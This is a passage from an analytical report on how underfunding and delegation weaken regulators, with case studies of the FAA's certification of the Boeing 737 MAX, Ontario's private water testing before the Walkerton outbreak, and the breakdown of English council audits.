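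Their interpretation is plausible but not certain, because nobody can count the violations that the SEC missed. If firms had not changed their behaviour, a better-funded SEC would probably have brought more cases, so a fall is some evidence of deterrence. Investigations also rose at first, which suggests that the SEC had not simply become less active. But a regulator may bring fewer cases because it has changed its priorities. When the SEC announced its results for fiscal 2025, its leaders linked the lower numbers to a greater focus on fraud and less interest in some violations that their predecessors had pursued, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC's Latest Enforcement Results and Budget Request Affirm Focus on Fraud* (2026). The statistical model also assumes that a budget cut has the opposite effect of a budget increase.

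These studies support the second link in the claim about underfunded regulators, that a body without enough money can no longer do its work. The study of savings institutions provides strong evidence that firms behave differently when they lose supervisors, and the SEC study provides weaker evidence that budgets have a similar effect. Neither study tests the third link, the transfer of work to private providers. In the Dallas district, the supervisors' work mostly went undone until staff from other districts arrived, and the SEC study does not measure private checking.

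### Specialists, backlogs and borrowed data

Losing staff weakens inspection more than the drop in headcount suggests if the most skilled people leave first. Industry will usually pay more for an inspector who understands a refinery's control system or a bank's derivatives than for one who checks routine forms. A regulator on a tight budget cannot match these offers, and heavier workloads give specialists another reason to leave. The problem should be worst where industry pays far more than government, as in AI.

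Evidence from the IRS and EPA fits this account but does not show that pay was the cause. The IRS's workforce shrank by 22 percent between 2010 and 2018, but CBO reports that the number of revenue agents, who handle its most complex examinations, fell by 35 percent. The share of corporations with at least $20 billion in assets that the IRS examined fell from 98.0 percent in 2010 to 49.9 percent in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internal Revenue Service's Enforcement Budget and Tax Compliance*. EPA managers told the agency's Office of Inspector General that junior staff could not replace the expertise of many of the people who had left.

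Suppose that, in the worked example, the experienced inspectors leave and the chance that a visit finds the breach falls from 50 to 25 percent. The expected penalty after the 40 percent cut is then £50,000 instead of £100,000. If a later government restores all 50 posts but fills them with trainees, the inspectorate will again make 1,200 visits, and the expected penalty will rise only to £150,000. The firm would still save more than that by cheating, at least until the trainees had learned the job. The Dallas district had a similar problem after the move, when the share of trainees among its examiners was about twice the average across all districts.

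Good inspectors also need money for travel, equipment and laboratory work. The EPA's inspector general asked enforcement staff whether they had enough of these for inspections. For 2006 to 2008, 56 percent said they had, compared with 28 percent for 2017 and 2018. An inspector who cannot pay for a water sample may still make the visit, and the visit will count as an inspection in the annual figures.

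Backlogs grow even if the budget stops falling. A regulator that receives 100 cases a year and can close only 90 has 50 unfinished cases after five years, more than half a year's work. Clearing them takes inspectors away from routine visits, and delay can make each case more expensive. Kandrac and Schlusche found that, among savings institutions that eventually failed, those in the Dallas district were about three times as likely as others to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing. They also found that failures in the district cost at least 30 percentage points more, as a share of the institution's assets. They attribute the higher cost to slow closures and poorer-quality assets.

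A regulator that cannot visit firms will rely more on what firms report about themselves, which can be misleading. After the supervisors left, savings institutions in the district used accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses to report capital ratios 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have. Without these items, their capital ratios were about 1 percentage point lower. An official who read only the reports would have thought the institutions were becoming stronger.

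### Doing more with fewer inspectors

Better technology or targeting can make up for some lost staff. At the IRS, for example, revenue from collection work rose by 17 percent from fiscal 2023 to 2025, enough to offset declines in all other kinds of enforcement revenue, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. Most of the increase came from automated notices. In 2025, the IRS sent about 3.2 million of them to individuals who had not filed a return, up from none in 2023.

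The gain was partly a rebound, because the IRS had paused many notices during the pandemic. Automation did not prevent a decline once the staff cuts began. Total enforcement revenue fell from $98.7 billion in fiscal 2024 to $93.8 billion in 2025, The Fiscal Times reports, and revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion to $6.5 billion. Treasury officials later told Reuters that enforcement revenue had risen 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal 2026 (*Tax Enforcement Weakened After Trump Job Cuts, IRS Data Shows*, reposted by The Jackpot). It is too early to say how much of the loss is permanent, but the figures suggest that staff who chase known debts are easier to replace with machines than auditors who look for hidden income.

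Targeting may help more with inspections of physical sites. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which allowed them to measure the effect of an inspection. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. They then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. In their simulation, OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces, but it had not tried this in practice.

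If the inspectorate in the example achieved the full doubling, its 400 remaining visits would do as much good as 800 of the old ones. That gain, equal to 400 old visits, would make up for only half of the 800 lost. An inspectorate that was already choosing its sites well would gain less.

Deterrence depends on whether the inspectorate can tell which firms are tempted to cheat. Suppose it considers 500 of its 2,000 sites risky and makes 300 of its 400 visits there. Those sites still have a 60 percent chance of a visit, and their expected penalty stays at £300,000. The other 1,500 sites share 100 visits, and their expected penalty falls to about £33,000. If the inspectorate has classified the sites correctly, the lower penalty does little harm, but any firm that gets itself classified as safe faces little deterrent to cheating.

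Firms can influence the list of workplaces to inspect when they supply the data behind it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that are obeying the law, while it misses others whose low rates result from inaccurate reporting. The paper proposes adding other warning signs, such as financial trouble. An inspectorate can also keep some random visits to check whether its data are accurate, but these are easy to cut when staff are short because the sites look safe in the data.

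## Handing checks to the firm's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, lets aircraft manufacturers' employees decide on its behalf whether large parts of a new design meet its safety rules. This goes further than using a firm's data, which a regulator can still judge for itself. The manufacturer collects the evidence and judges much of it, while the FAA writes the rules, issues the final approval and can punish violations.

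Congress began to examine this arrangement closely after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators found that a few dozen FAA staff had been overseeing about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and a shortage of money was only one of its reasons.

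### How the FAA came to delegate

The practice has existed in some form since the 1920s, according to FAA testimony published by the US Department of Transportation, and Congress has repeatedly expanded it since creating the FAA in 1958. Other countries' aviation authorities delegate too.

Before 2005, the FAA relied heavily on "designated engineering representatives", people it appointed to examine and test aircraft on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it delegates to a company instead of a person. The new programme merged several older schemes, covered more tasks and admitted more companies, and took four years to put fully in place. The FAA intended to hand over checks on well-understood, low-risk designs so that its own engineers could concentrate on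 whatever was new or critical to safety.

The history of the programme in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) suggests three reasons for delegating. The FAA had limited staff. Manufacturers' engineers knew their own products better than any official could, and this mattered more as aircraft became more complex. Manufacturers also wanted faster approvals. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process, and the agency set up a committee with co-chairs from the FAA and Boeing. The committee's recommendations led the FAA to expand the ODA programme. In the reorganization that followed, it aimed to make approvals quicker and their timing more predictable.

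Around the time of the first crash, Congress was still directing the FAA to delegate more certification tasks, in a law passed in 2018. AIN (2019), an aviation news outlet, noted that lawmakers were criticizing the delegation programme only six months after Congress had encouraged its full use. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that in 2018 four US manufacturers were already approving about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

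### How a delegated approval works

The process has five steps:

1. The FAA gives a company a letter of designation, which allows it to act for the agency.
2. The company sets up a unit of employees to do this work. During the 737 MAX project, their title was "authorized representatives". A company with long experience, such as Boeing, appoints and manages them itself with little FAA involvement.
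3. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification tasks to keep and which to delegate. It can change the division as the project goes on.
4. The company must show that its design meets the rules. For delegated tasks, its authorized representatives examine the tests and inspections and decide whether it has done so.
5. The FAA reviews a selection of the representatives' work, in principle the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

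Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before the manufacturer can deliver it. The FAA can delegate this decision as well.

The representatives still work for the manufacturer, which pays and supervises them. So did many of the designated engineers under the older system, but they dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work. Under the newer programme, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the agency's specialists. This spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that it also prevented representatives from raising concerns freely. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, a check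 he thought no longer existed.

The FAA says this is not self-certification because it keeps strict authority over the process. Legally, there is a difference because only the FAA can issue the type certificate. In practice, the difference matters only to the extent that the agency has enough skilled people to review what the manufacturer's employees have approved.

### Forty-five staff and 1,500 representatives

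The FAA ran a separate office in Seattle to oversee Boeing. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. The inspector general counted 42 employees and 23 engineers. Both put the number of Boeing representatives at about 1,500, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer.

A supervisor who checks only a sample of decisions can oversee many people, so this ratio alone does not prove that the office was too small. But the FAA's engineers also had to make the decisions the agency had kept, and the office had only two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. The technical review concluded that the office might have too few engineers for both jobs, and that the engineers it had might lack the necessary experience.

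The FAA delegated much more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Some of this may have been reasonable, since a regulator can let go of a task once it understands the design. But the FAA also handed over work it had first kept on safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the new software that contributed to both crashes. The FAA had meant to do its own review of new, safety-critical features such as MCAS.

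The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA delegated so much of the 737 MAX's certification because it had too few staff. It also concluded that poor communication within the agency made the problem worse by leaving specialists unaware of important facts about MCAS.

### What the FAA did not hear

MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

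Boeing had evidence years earlier that pilots might not react in time. In November 2012, during a simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Several authorized representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required them to.

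At least two other concerns did not reach the FAA. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling an aircraft, a representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but decided there was no real violation of a requirement. Another representative worried about what MCAS would do if the sensor failed, but his colleagues largely dismissed the concern.

These representatives did not falsify anything, and some of them asked the right questions. The weakness was that they put those questions to Boeing colleagues, who could answer that the design met the requirements as written. An FAA engineer with the same doubts could have taken them to the agency. When Boeing's staff settled what counted as a violation, they were in effect also deciding what the rules meant, which Mendelson warns private checkers can do.

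In 2013, Boeing employees feared that if they described MCAS as a new function, the FAA might demand more certification work and more pilot training. A representative approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing disputes this account. Its lawyer told the committee in 2020 that the employees had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same record showed the employees planned to use the name internally and describe the system differently to others.

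There is also some evidence that Boeing's representatives felt pressure from the company. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had some warning of the problem by 2015, when it settled 13 enforcement investigations with Boeing and required the holders of the two most senior posts in the company's ODA unit to stop advocating for Boeing.

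The committee's conclusions call for some caution because its Democratic staff wrote the report. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But most of the facts above come from Boeing's records, the inspector general or the technical review, and do not depend on the committee's judgment. The committee's claim that FAA specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS is harder to verify, though it draws on the technical review.

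Some of the failure had little to do with delegation. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly to a malfunction because the whole industry assumed it, and an FAA engineer who had not seen the simulator result might have done the same. The agency's own reviewers had missed serious problems before. After a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA had not noticed.

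More staff would not have helped where FAA managers overruled the technical experts they already had. The committee found that senior managers sided with Boeing against those experts over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

### Did a shortage cause the transfer?

Underfunding probably did not cause delegation as a whole. The practice began before the FAA existed, and Congress extended it for many years, partly because manufacturers had the expertise and wanted quick decisions. Even a well-funded FAA would probably have left many routine approvals to the engineers who knew the aircraft best.

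Defenders of the system can also point to its record. At a Senate hearing in March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94 percent since 1997. In the previous ten years, one passenger had died in over 90 million US airline flights. Elwell also said that the certification process had produced safe designs for decades (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *The State of Airline Safety*, 2023, hearing transcript).

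This record is good evidence that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but weaker evidence for the ODA programme in particular. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also prevent accidents, and many of the aircraft flying in those years must have been approved before the programme took full effect in 2009. The record covers accidents in the United States, so it excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

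Staff shortages explain the later growth of delegation better than they explain its origins. In 2015, when manufacturers were asking the FAA to expand the ODA programme, union representatives told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the FAA already had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee its existing designees. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, three unions objected to a plan they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They warned that audits after approval were unlikely to find unsafe features. The unions had an interest in more FAA jobs, but the technical review later reached a similar conclusion about the Boeing office.

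The evidence does not show that anyone deliberately underfunded the FAA, or even that a budget cut caused the shortage of engineers. An office can have too few engineers because Congress gives the agency too little money, because managers spend the money elsewhere, or because good engineers prefer to work for Boeing. The inspector general found in 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee its designees. An agency in that position would struggle to show Congress that it was short of staff, and Congress could easily expand delegation without paying for the extra supervision.

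The inspector general also found that the FAA's inspectors and engineers lacked the guidance and data to concentrate on the greatest risks, so they often reported paperwork errors instead of problems that could threaten an aircraft. More money could have paid for better tools, but managers would still have needed to learn how to use them.

In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety organization that ended in February 2020, 52 percent of respondents did not think it devoted enough resources and people to safety, and 43 percent thought it did not delegate certification work appropriately. But 71 percent believed their immediate manager supported safety. Only a quarter of the organization's 7,147 employees responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

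The FAA therefore fits the claim about underfunded regulators only in part. It chose to delegate for several reasons, then lacked the capacity to supervise the delegated work. The evidence is weakest for the first of the four links, that someone withheld money.

### The price of taking the work back

After the crashes, senators asked why the FAA should not do more of the work itself. Elwell replied that doing all aircraft certification internally would take 10,000 new employees and cost $1.8 billion, according to NDTV's *Need $1.8 Billion, 10,000 New Workers To Certify Alone* (2019). AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) specifies that the $1.8 billion would be an additional annual cost.

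The estimated number of employees is well above the 7,147 people who worked in the FAA's entire aviation safety organization when it ran its survey. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, called the estimate "a little bit of straw man" and said it deflected from serious concerns about how much the FAA had delegated to Boeing.

Cruz had a point, because the FAA could have delegated less without ending delegation altogether. The technical review recommended only that the agency become more directly involved in the safety-critical parts of a project. Elwell's figures work out to an average of $180,000 per employee, which gives a rough idea of what smaller changes would cost.

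| Change | Extra FAA staff | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Double the staff of the Boeing office | 45 | $8.1 million |
| Add ten times its existing staff | 450 | $81 million |
| Replace every Boeing representative | 1,500 | $270 million |
| Take back all certification, by Elwell's estimate | 10,000 | $1.8 billion |

Doubling the FAA's Boeing office would have cost less than half of one percent of Elwell's estimate of the cost of ending delegation. This calculation is rough, because senior aircraft engineers may cost more than the average employee and some of Boeing's representatives may not do this work full time. It also assumes that the FAA could hire enough engineers, which might take more than money because Boeing and its suppliers compete for them.

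Congress kept delegation, but its 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act required a panel of experts to review the system. In later testimony published by the US Department of Transportation, the head of the FAA said he had ordered Boeing to produce a plan to fix its quality problems and address the panel's recommendations. The agency also put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and commissioned an independent analysis of possible reforms to delegation.

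The FAA did take back one task completely for several years. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for newly built 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. The agency's own inspectors issued the certificates instead. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) returned part of this authority, and Boeing and the agency then issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

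The alternating weeks let the FAA compare the two kinds of checker on the same production lines. The FAA (2026) reported that findings on production quality over eight months were comparable whoever issued the certificates. This is better evidence for delegation than a general safety record, because the aircraft and factories were the same. But the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and Boeing knew that the agency was watching closely and would use the results to decide Boeing's future authority. Boeing's representatives might behave differently without that scrutiny.

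The trial also covered only the last stage of production. As Airways points out, an airworthiness certificate applies to an individual aircraft, and the decision in July did not concern approval of the underlying designs. An inspector who confirms that a 737 MAX matches its approved design will not discover that the design is dangerous. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the FAA should trust a manufacturer to judge a system like MCAS.

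Design approval is also much harder to take back than the issuing of airworthiness certificates, for which the FAA needed inspectors who could check finished aircraft against an approved design. To judge a flight control system, the agency needs engineers who understand it nearly as well as the people who built it, and engineers gain much of that understanding by working on such approvals. The technical review found that the FAA engineers who reviewed the 737 MAX might have lacked the insight to assess it because they had been so little involved.

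So delegation can weaken a regulator even if its budget never falls. When a manufacturer's employees handle a project, they gain experience that the regulator's engineers would otherwise have gained. A later government that wants to take the work back must pay to hire and train replacements, and accept slower approvals while they learn. The expense grows the longer the arrangement lasts, and officials can cite it, as Elwell did, as a reason to keep delegating. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization in May 2025 for another three years.

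## Handing checks to outside private providers

In 1996 the Canadian province of Ontario stopped testing towns' drinking water for bacteria, and private laboratories took over most of the work. In 2015 the British government closed the Audit Commission, which was responsible for auditing English councils, and left the audits to private firms. The laboratories and audit firms were more independent than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, because they were not employees of the organizations they checked. Both arrangements still failed, though careless checking was not the main reason in either case.

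### The end of public water testing in Ontario

Until 1996, Ontario had 17 public laboratories that tested water for towns. The environment ministry ran four and the health ministry ran 13. If a laboratory found signs of contamination, a provincial guideline told it to notify the environment ministry's local office, which notified the local medical officer of health. That official could advise residents to boil their water. The guideline was not legally binding. O'Connor, the judge who later investigated the system, considered a non-binding guideline acceptable while the laboratories belonged to the government (*Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, 2002).

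Private laboratories began entering the market in 1993, when the environment ministry started charging towns for routine tests. After 16 months, only one municipality had left the ministry's laboratories, according to *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, a chapter of O'Connor's Walkerton Inquiry report.

Senior officials nevertheless agreed in January 1995 to recommend that the ministry stop this work. They thought competent private laboratories could do it, and they did not want the ministry to appear to compete with them. The year before, the head of the ministry's laboratory branch had pointed out that withdrawing would require more staff to "support, regulate, monitor and accredit" private laboratories. In June 1995 another official recommended spreading the change over two or three years to give private laboratories time to prepare.

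Ontario elected a new government that month, and it wanted savings quickly. In February 1996 the cabinet approved cuts of C$200.8 million to the environment ministry over two years. Because of the cuts, the ministry eventually lost more than 750 employees, over 30 percent of its staff. One of the savings came from ending routine water tests. The government shortened the transition to six months, then to four, then to two. The ministry assigned no extra staff to regulate private laboratories. These laboratories did not need a licence or accreditation, and did not have to employ a scientist. In 1996 only six were accredited for bacterial tests.

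Officials had proposed the privatization before the deepest cuts and had reasons for it other than money. But O'Connor found that the final decision resulted directly from the budget reductions, and the hurry to save money probably explains why the safeguards were missing. The government withdrew the public laboratories while they could still do the work, so the shortage of money led to the transfer without the public service failing first.

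The cuts look more like austerity than a deliberate attempt to disable the ministry. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Ministry of the Environment Budget Reductions*, the government's central agencies set the targets for the cuts without asking whether the ministry could still carry out its legal duties. But an internal document from January 1998 described the ministry as "particularly hard hit" compared with others and put the fall in its budget since 1995–96 at 48.4 percent.

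### The missing duty to report

Private laboratories worked for the towns that hired them, and following the guideline meant giving a client's results to the government when no law required it. Some laboratories knew about the guideline but chose not to follow it, because the international standard they worked to required them to keep clients' information confidential. Others did not know the guideline existed.

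Ontario had already addressed this problem for medical laboratories. It licensed the laboratories that tested blood and other human samples, and required them by regulation to report certain infections to the medical officer of health within 24 hours. The government did not extend this duty to laboratories that tested drinking water.

Officials had some warning even before the transfer. In a survey in late 1995, only six of the 21 local health units that replied said the environment ministry was notifying them directly of bad results, as the guideline required. Stronger evidence came after the transfer, in January 1997, when John Tooley, a supervisor in one of the ministry's local offices, told a ministry lawyer that he could "almost guarantee" that private laboratories did not notify the ministry "in the vast majority of cases". He added that the number of poor results reported to the ministry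 had "dropped dramatically" since its own laboratories stopped testing. Viewed alone, that drop could have been mistaken for an improvement in water quality.

The lawyer doubted that a new regulation was "even a starter" with a government that wanted fewer of them. That August, the health minister took the unusual step of writing to the environment minister to ask for a change in the law, or at least an assurance that health officials would hear about contamination. The environment minister replied that the guideline already dealt with the matter.

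Lack of money is therefore only part of the explanation for the missing rule. The lawyer mentioned that a reporting duty would take up the time of front-line staff, whose numbers the government had cut. But O'Connor attributed the failure at least partly to the government's dislike of regulation. A better-funded ministry under the same government might have made the same mistake.

### The Walkerton outbreak

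In 2000, a public utilities commission ran the water supply in Walkerton, a town of about 4,800 people in southern Ontario. In May of that year, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well, Well 5, and the operators did not add enough chlorine to kill them. The farmer had spread the manure properly, and O'Connor did not blame him.

The utility's employees took samples on 15 May and sent them to A&L Canada Laboratories. The laboratory found gross contamination and told the utility's general manager, Stan Koebel, on 17 May. It did not tell the ministry or the medical officer of health. When health officials asked Koebel about the water on 19 and 20 May, he assured them it was safe. On 21 May, after a hospital laboratory had confirmed that a patient was infected with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, the officials advised residents to boil their water. They did not see A&L's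 results until 23 May. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill.

A&L mainly served farms, had no microbiologist on its staff and lacked accreditation for the tests it was doing. O'Connor nevertheless found that its results were accurate and that the lack of compulsory accreditation made no difference in Walkerton. But the results did not reach anyone who would act on them.

Whether health officials learned of contamination depended on which company a town hired. The town's previous laboratory, G.A.P. EnviroMicrobial Services, chose to follow the reporting guideline, so contamination a few weeks earlier might have been reported. Its president had been a microbiologist at one of the ministry's laboratories until that laboratory closed. G.A.P. gave up routine testing in April 2000 because of competitive pressure to cut costs.

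### What O'Connor attributed to each cause

O'Connor kept the faults of the operators, the change of laboratories and the wider budget cuts apart, and they had different effects.

| Cause | What went wrong | Effect, in O'Connor's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Local operators | They did not measure chlorine at Well 5 each day | Daily measurements would very likely have made the outbreak much smaller |
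| Local operators | Koebel hid the bad results from health officials | Telling them on 19 May would probably have prevented at least 300 to 400 illnesses |
| Change of laboratories | No law required A&L to notify officials | A report on 17 May would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, but very probably no deaths |
| Cuts to inspection and approvals | The ministry had less time to look for problems | It was less likely to prevent or limit the outbreak |

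Koebel's silence and A&L's failure to notify officials affected the same people, so the illnesses in those two rows should not be added. Either a call from the laboratory or an honest answer from Koebel would have led officials to warn residents by 19 May. The missing reporting rule therefore accounts for roughly 13 to 17 percent of the illnesses. A warning on 18 May, which O'Connor thought possible, might have prevented 400 to 500 illnesses and perhaps one death.

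The operators' misconduct began long before the cuts. For more than 20 years, the utility's employees had skipped most of the daily chlorine measurements and entered made-up figures in the records. They believed the untreated water was safe and often drank it themselves. But they lacked the training to see that Well 5 needed continuous monitoring equipment, so O'Connor rejected the government's argument that they alone were responsible. The ministry should have required this equipment, which would have sounded an alarm and prevented the outbreak.

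The ministry's failure to do so also had causes other than money. It approved Well 5 in 1979 without operating conditions, although the risk of contamination from the surface was known. In 1994 the province's guideline began to call for continuous monitoring of such wells, but the ministry had no programme for revisiting old approvals. Its inspectors visited Walkerton in 1991, before any of the cuts, and again in 1995 and 1998, and each time they missed both the danger at Well 5 and the false records.

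Money probably mattered more after the 1998 inspection. Inspectors had found too little chlorine for the third time in a row, and *E. coli* was turning up more often in treated water. The ministry should have followed up with another inspection, preferably unannounced, but it had not scheduled one when the outbreak began more than two years later.

The number of staff in the local office had not fallen much, but their workload had grown. Between 1994–95 and 1999–2000, the office's inspections of municipal water systems fell from 16 to 10 a year, and the share of staff time spent on these systems fell by half. By 1999–2000, its environmental officers could spend an average of 7.7 hours a year supervising each system. O'Connor concluded that the cuts made a follow-up visit to Walkerton less likely, though he found no direct evidence that they prevented one.

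The cabinet had known that the cuts carried risks of this kind. The ministry's business plan warned that there would be fewer inspections and that more illegal conduct might go undetected, possibly harming human health. Ministers and senior officials later testified that they had thought the risks manageable, but nobody had analysed them. The government left these warnings out of the published version of the plan, which promised reforms "without lowering the current high level of environmental protection in Ontario".

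### Repairing the system without taking the work back

In August 2000, three months after the outbreak, Ontario required laboratories to report contamination directly to the ministry, the medical officer of health and the water system's operator. It also made accreditation compulsory for the main drinking water tests. Private companies kept most of the work. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of Laboratories*, about 55 of the 79 laboratories that tested drinking water for bacteria were private by 2002.

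O'Connor recommended keeping testing in private laboratories, but he wanted the ministry to license them and inspect them when necessary, since accreditation would show whether a laboratory was competent but not whether it obeyed the province's rules. He also wanted the ministry to keep its own laboratory, partly because inspectors need to understand the work they inspect. Several parties told him that the expertise and equipment at the ministry's laboratory had been deteriorating for 10 to 15 years.

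The province later put its rules on drinking water and water testing into the *Safe Drinking Water Act, 2002*, and it has enforced the duty to report bad results even when the delay was fairly short. The law firm Siskinds describes a case in which a private laboratory, ALS Canada, confirmed bad results on a Saturday in 2008 but did not realize until the following Wednesday that it had to report them. The laboratory pleaded guilty in 2010.

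Some evidence suggests that Ontario's water became safer. Ohemeng and Grant cite a study in which the Sierra Club of Canada, an environmental group, raised the province's grade from B in 2001 to A-minus, the best in the country, five years after the outbreak. But Ontario had changed many things at once, including its rules for the water systems themselves, so the better grade does not show how much the reporting duty achieved. It does suggest that a province can have good water with private testing if the government regulates the testing.

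### Council audits in England

The British government announced in 2010 that it would abolish the Audit Commission, and closed it in 2015. It had not first underfunded the Commission until it could no longer work, and the Commission's auditors checked councils and other public bodies, not companies. The English case therefore tests whether a private market can replace a public auditor, but not the whole claim about underfunded regulators.

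A council's auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts are accurate and whether it has proper arrangements for getting value for money. The Audit Commission had appointed these auditors, some from its own staff and some from private firms. Under the system that replaced it, private firms do the audits and several organizations share the oversight. *Implementing the new local audit system* (2025), a plan by the ministry responsible for local government, sets out who does what:

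- Public Sector Audit Appointments chooses auditors for the councils that join its scheme, manages the contracts and sets the scale of fees.
- The National Audit Office, which audits central government, writes the code that local auditors must follow.
- The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, inspects the largest local audits.
- The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales licenses local auditors and inspects the smaller audits.

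The ministry was accountable for the system, but no single organization had the powers to run it. The minister Alison McGovern described those powers as "fragmented" in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Local Audit Office*, 2026).

By then the system had largely stopped producing audits on time. Only 1 percent of local bodies published audited accounts for 2022/23 by the deadline, according to *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026). A late audit is much less useful because a council may have set several more budgets before anyone discovers that its figures were wrong.

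The National Audit Office's *MHCLG advances devolution plans with expansion of Strategic Authorities* attributes the failure partly to long-standing problems in the market, including a lack of capacity. It also notes that accounts have become more complex and auditors must now meet higher standards.

The fee connects these explanations. Suppose that a council's audit takes 1,000 hours and pays £100,000, or £100 an hour, and that a firm could earn £90 an hour by auditing companies instead. The firm will want the council's work. If higher standards raise the work to 1,500 hours and the fee stays the same, the firm earns only about £67 an hour and will prefer to audit companies. The fee would have to rise to £135,000 to make the two equally attractive.

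Public Sector Audit Appointments can adjust a fee when an audit takes more work than expected, so the real system is less rigid than this. Higher fees would also take time to work, because firms would still have to find and train people who understand council accounts, and a shortage of auditors can therefore last for years after fees rise.

### Deadlines and disclaimed opinions

The government tried to clear the backlog with "backstop" dates, by which councils must publish audited accounts even if the auditor has not finished. An auditor who runs out of time issues a disclaimed opinion, which means the auditor has not done enough work to say whether the accounts are right. The backstop for the 2024/25 accounts was in February 2026, and the backstop for 2025/26 is in January 2027. The government has set further dates for accounts up to 2027/28.

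A council can now meet the deadline for publishing its accounts even if nobody has properly audited them. The number of late audits has therefore become a poor measure of how well the system works.

Disclaimed opinions also make later audits harder. An auditor normally relies on the previous year's closing figures as a starting point. If nobody has checked those figures, the new auditor must do extra work on them or limit the new opinion too. The government's *English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill guidance* calls the local audit system "broken" and says the government has offered up to £49 million to help councils clear their backlogs and pay for this extra work.

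### The Local Audit Office

The Redmond Review, an independent examination of local audit, reported in 2020. Six years later, an act of Parliament created the Local Audit Office, the government's main institutional response. The Office is a public body that will coordinate the audits of more than 500 local authorities, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway. The trade publication Local Government Lawyer calls it a "long-awaited response" to the crisis that followed the review. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee endorsed Bill Butler to chair the Office (Eichler (2026), in *MPs back Bill Butler as Local Audit Office chair*), and Eichler reported on 1 December that it had launched.

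Under the ministry's plan, the new body will take responsibility first for audit quality, then for the code that auditors follow, and in spring 2027 for appointing auditors and managing their contracts. It will also set the fees. Parliament has reunited much of the oversight that was split up when the Audit Commission was abolished, though it did not bring back the Commission in its old form.

The most significant change may be that the Office can carry out audits itself, set up a company to do so, or work with an existing firm. The ministry intends to create some public audit capacity because the private market has too little. Public auditors would give the Office an alternative when firms refused work or charged too much, and would help it judge what an audit should cost. But the Office must recruit from the same small group of specialists as the firms, so at first it may mostly move existing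 auditors between employers and add few new ones.

Private firms will remain central for several years. Public Sector Audit Appointments has extended its contracts with them until 2030, which the ministry says will give councils and firms certainty while the Office establishes itself. The extension is a sensible precaution when there are too few auditors, but it also shows how hard it is to undo a transfer once the public body has gone. The government cannot end the contracts quickly without risking even fewer audits.

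### Why one failure was easier to repair

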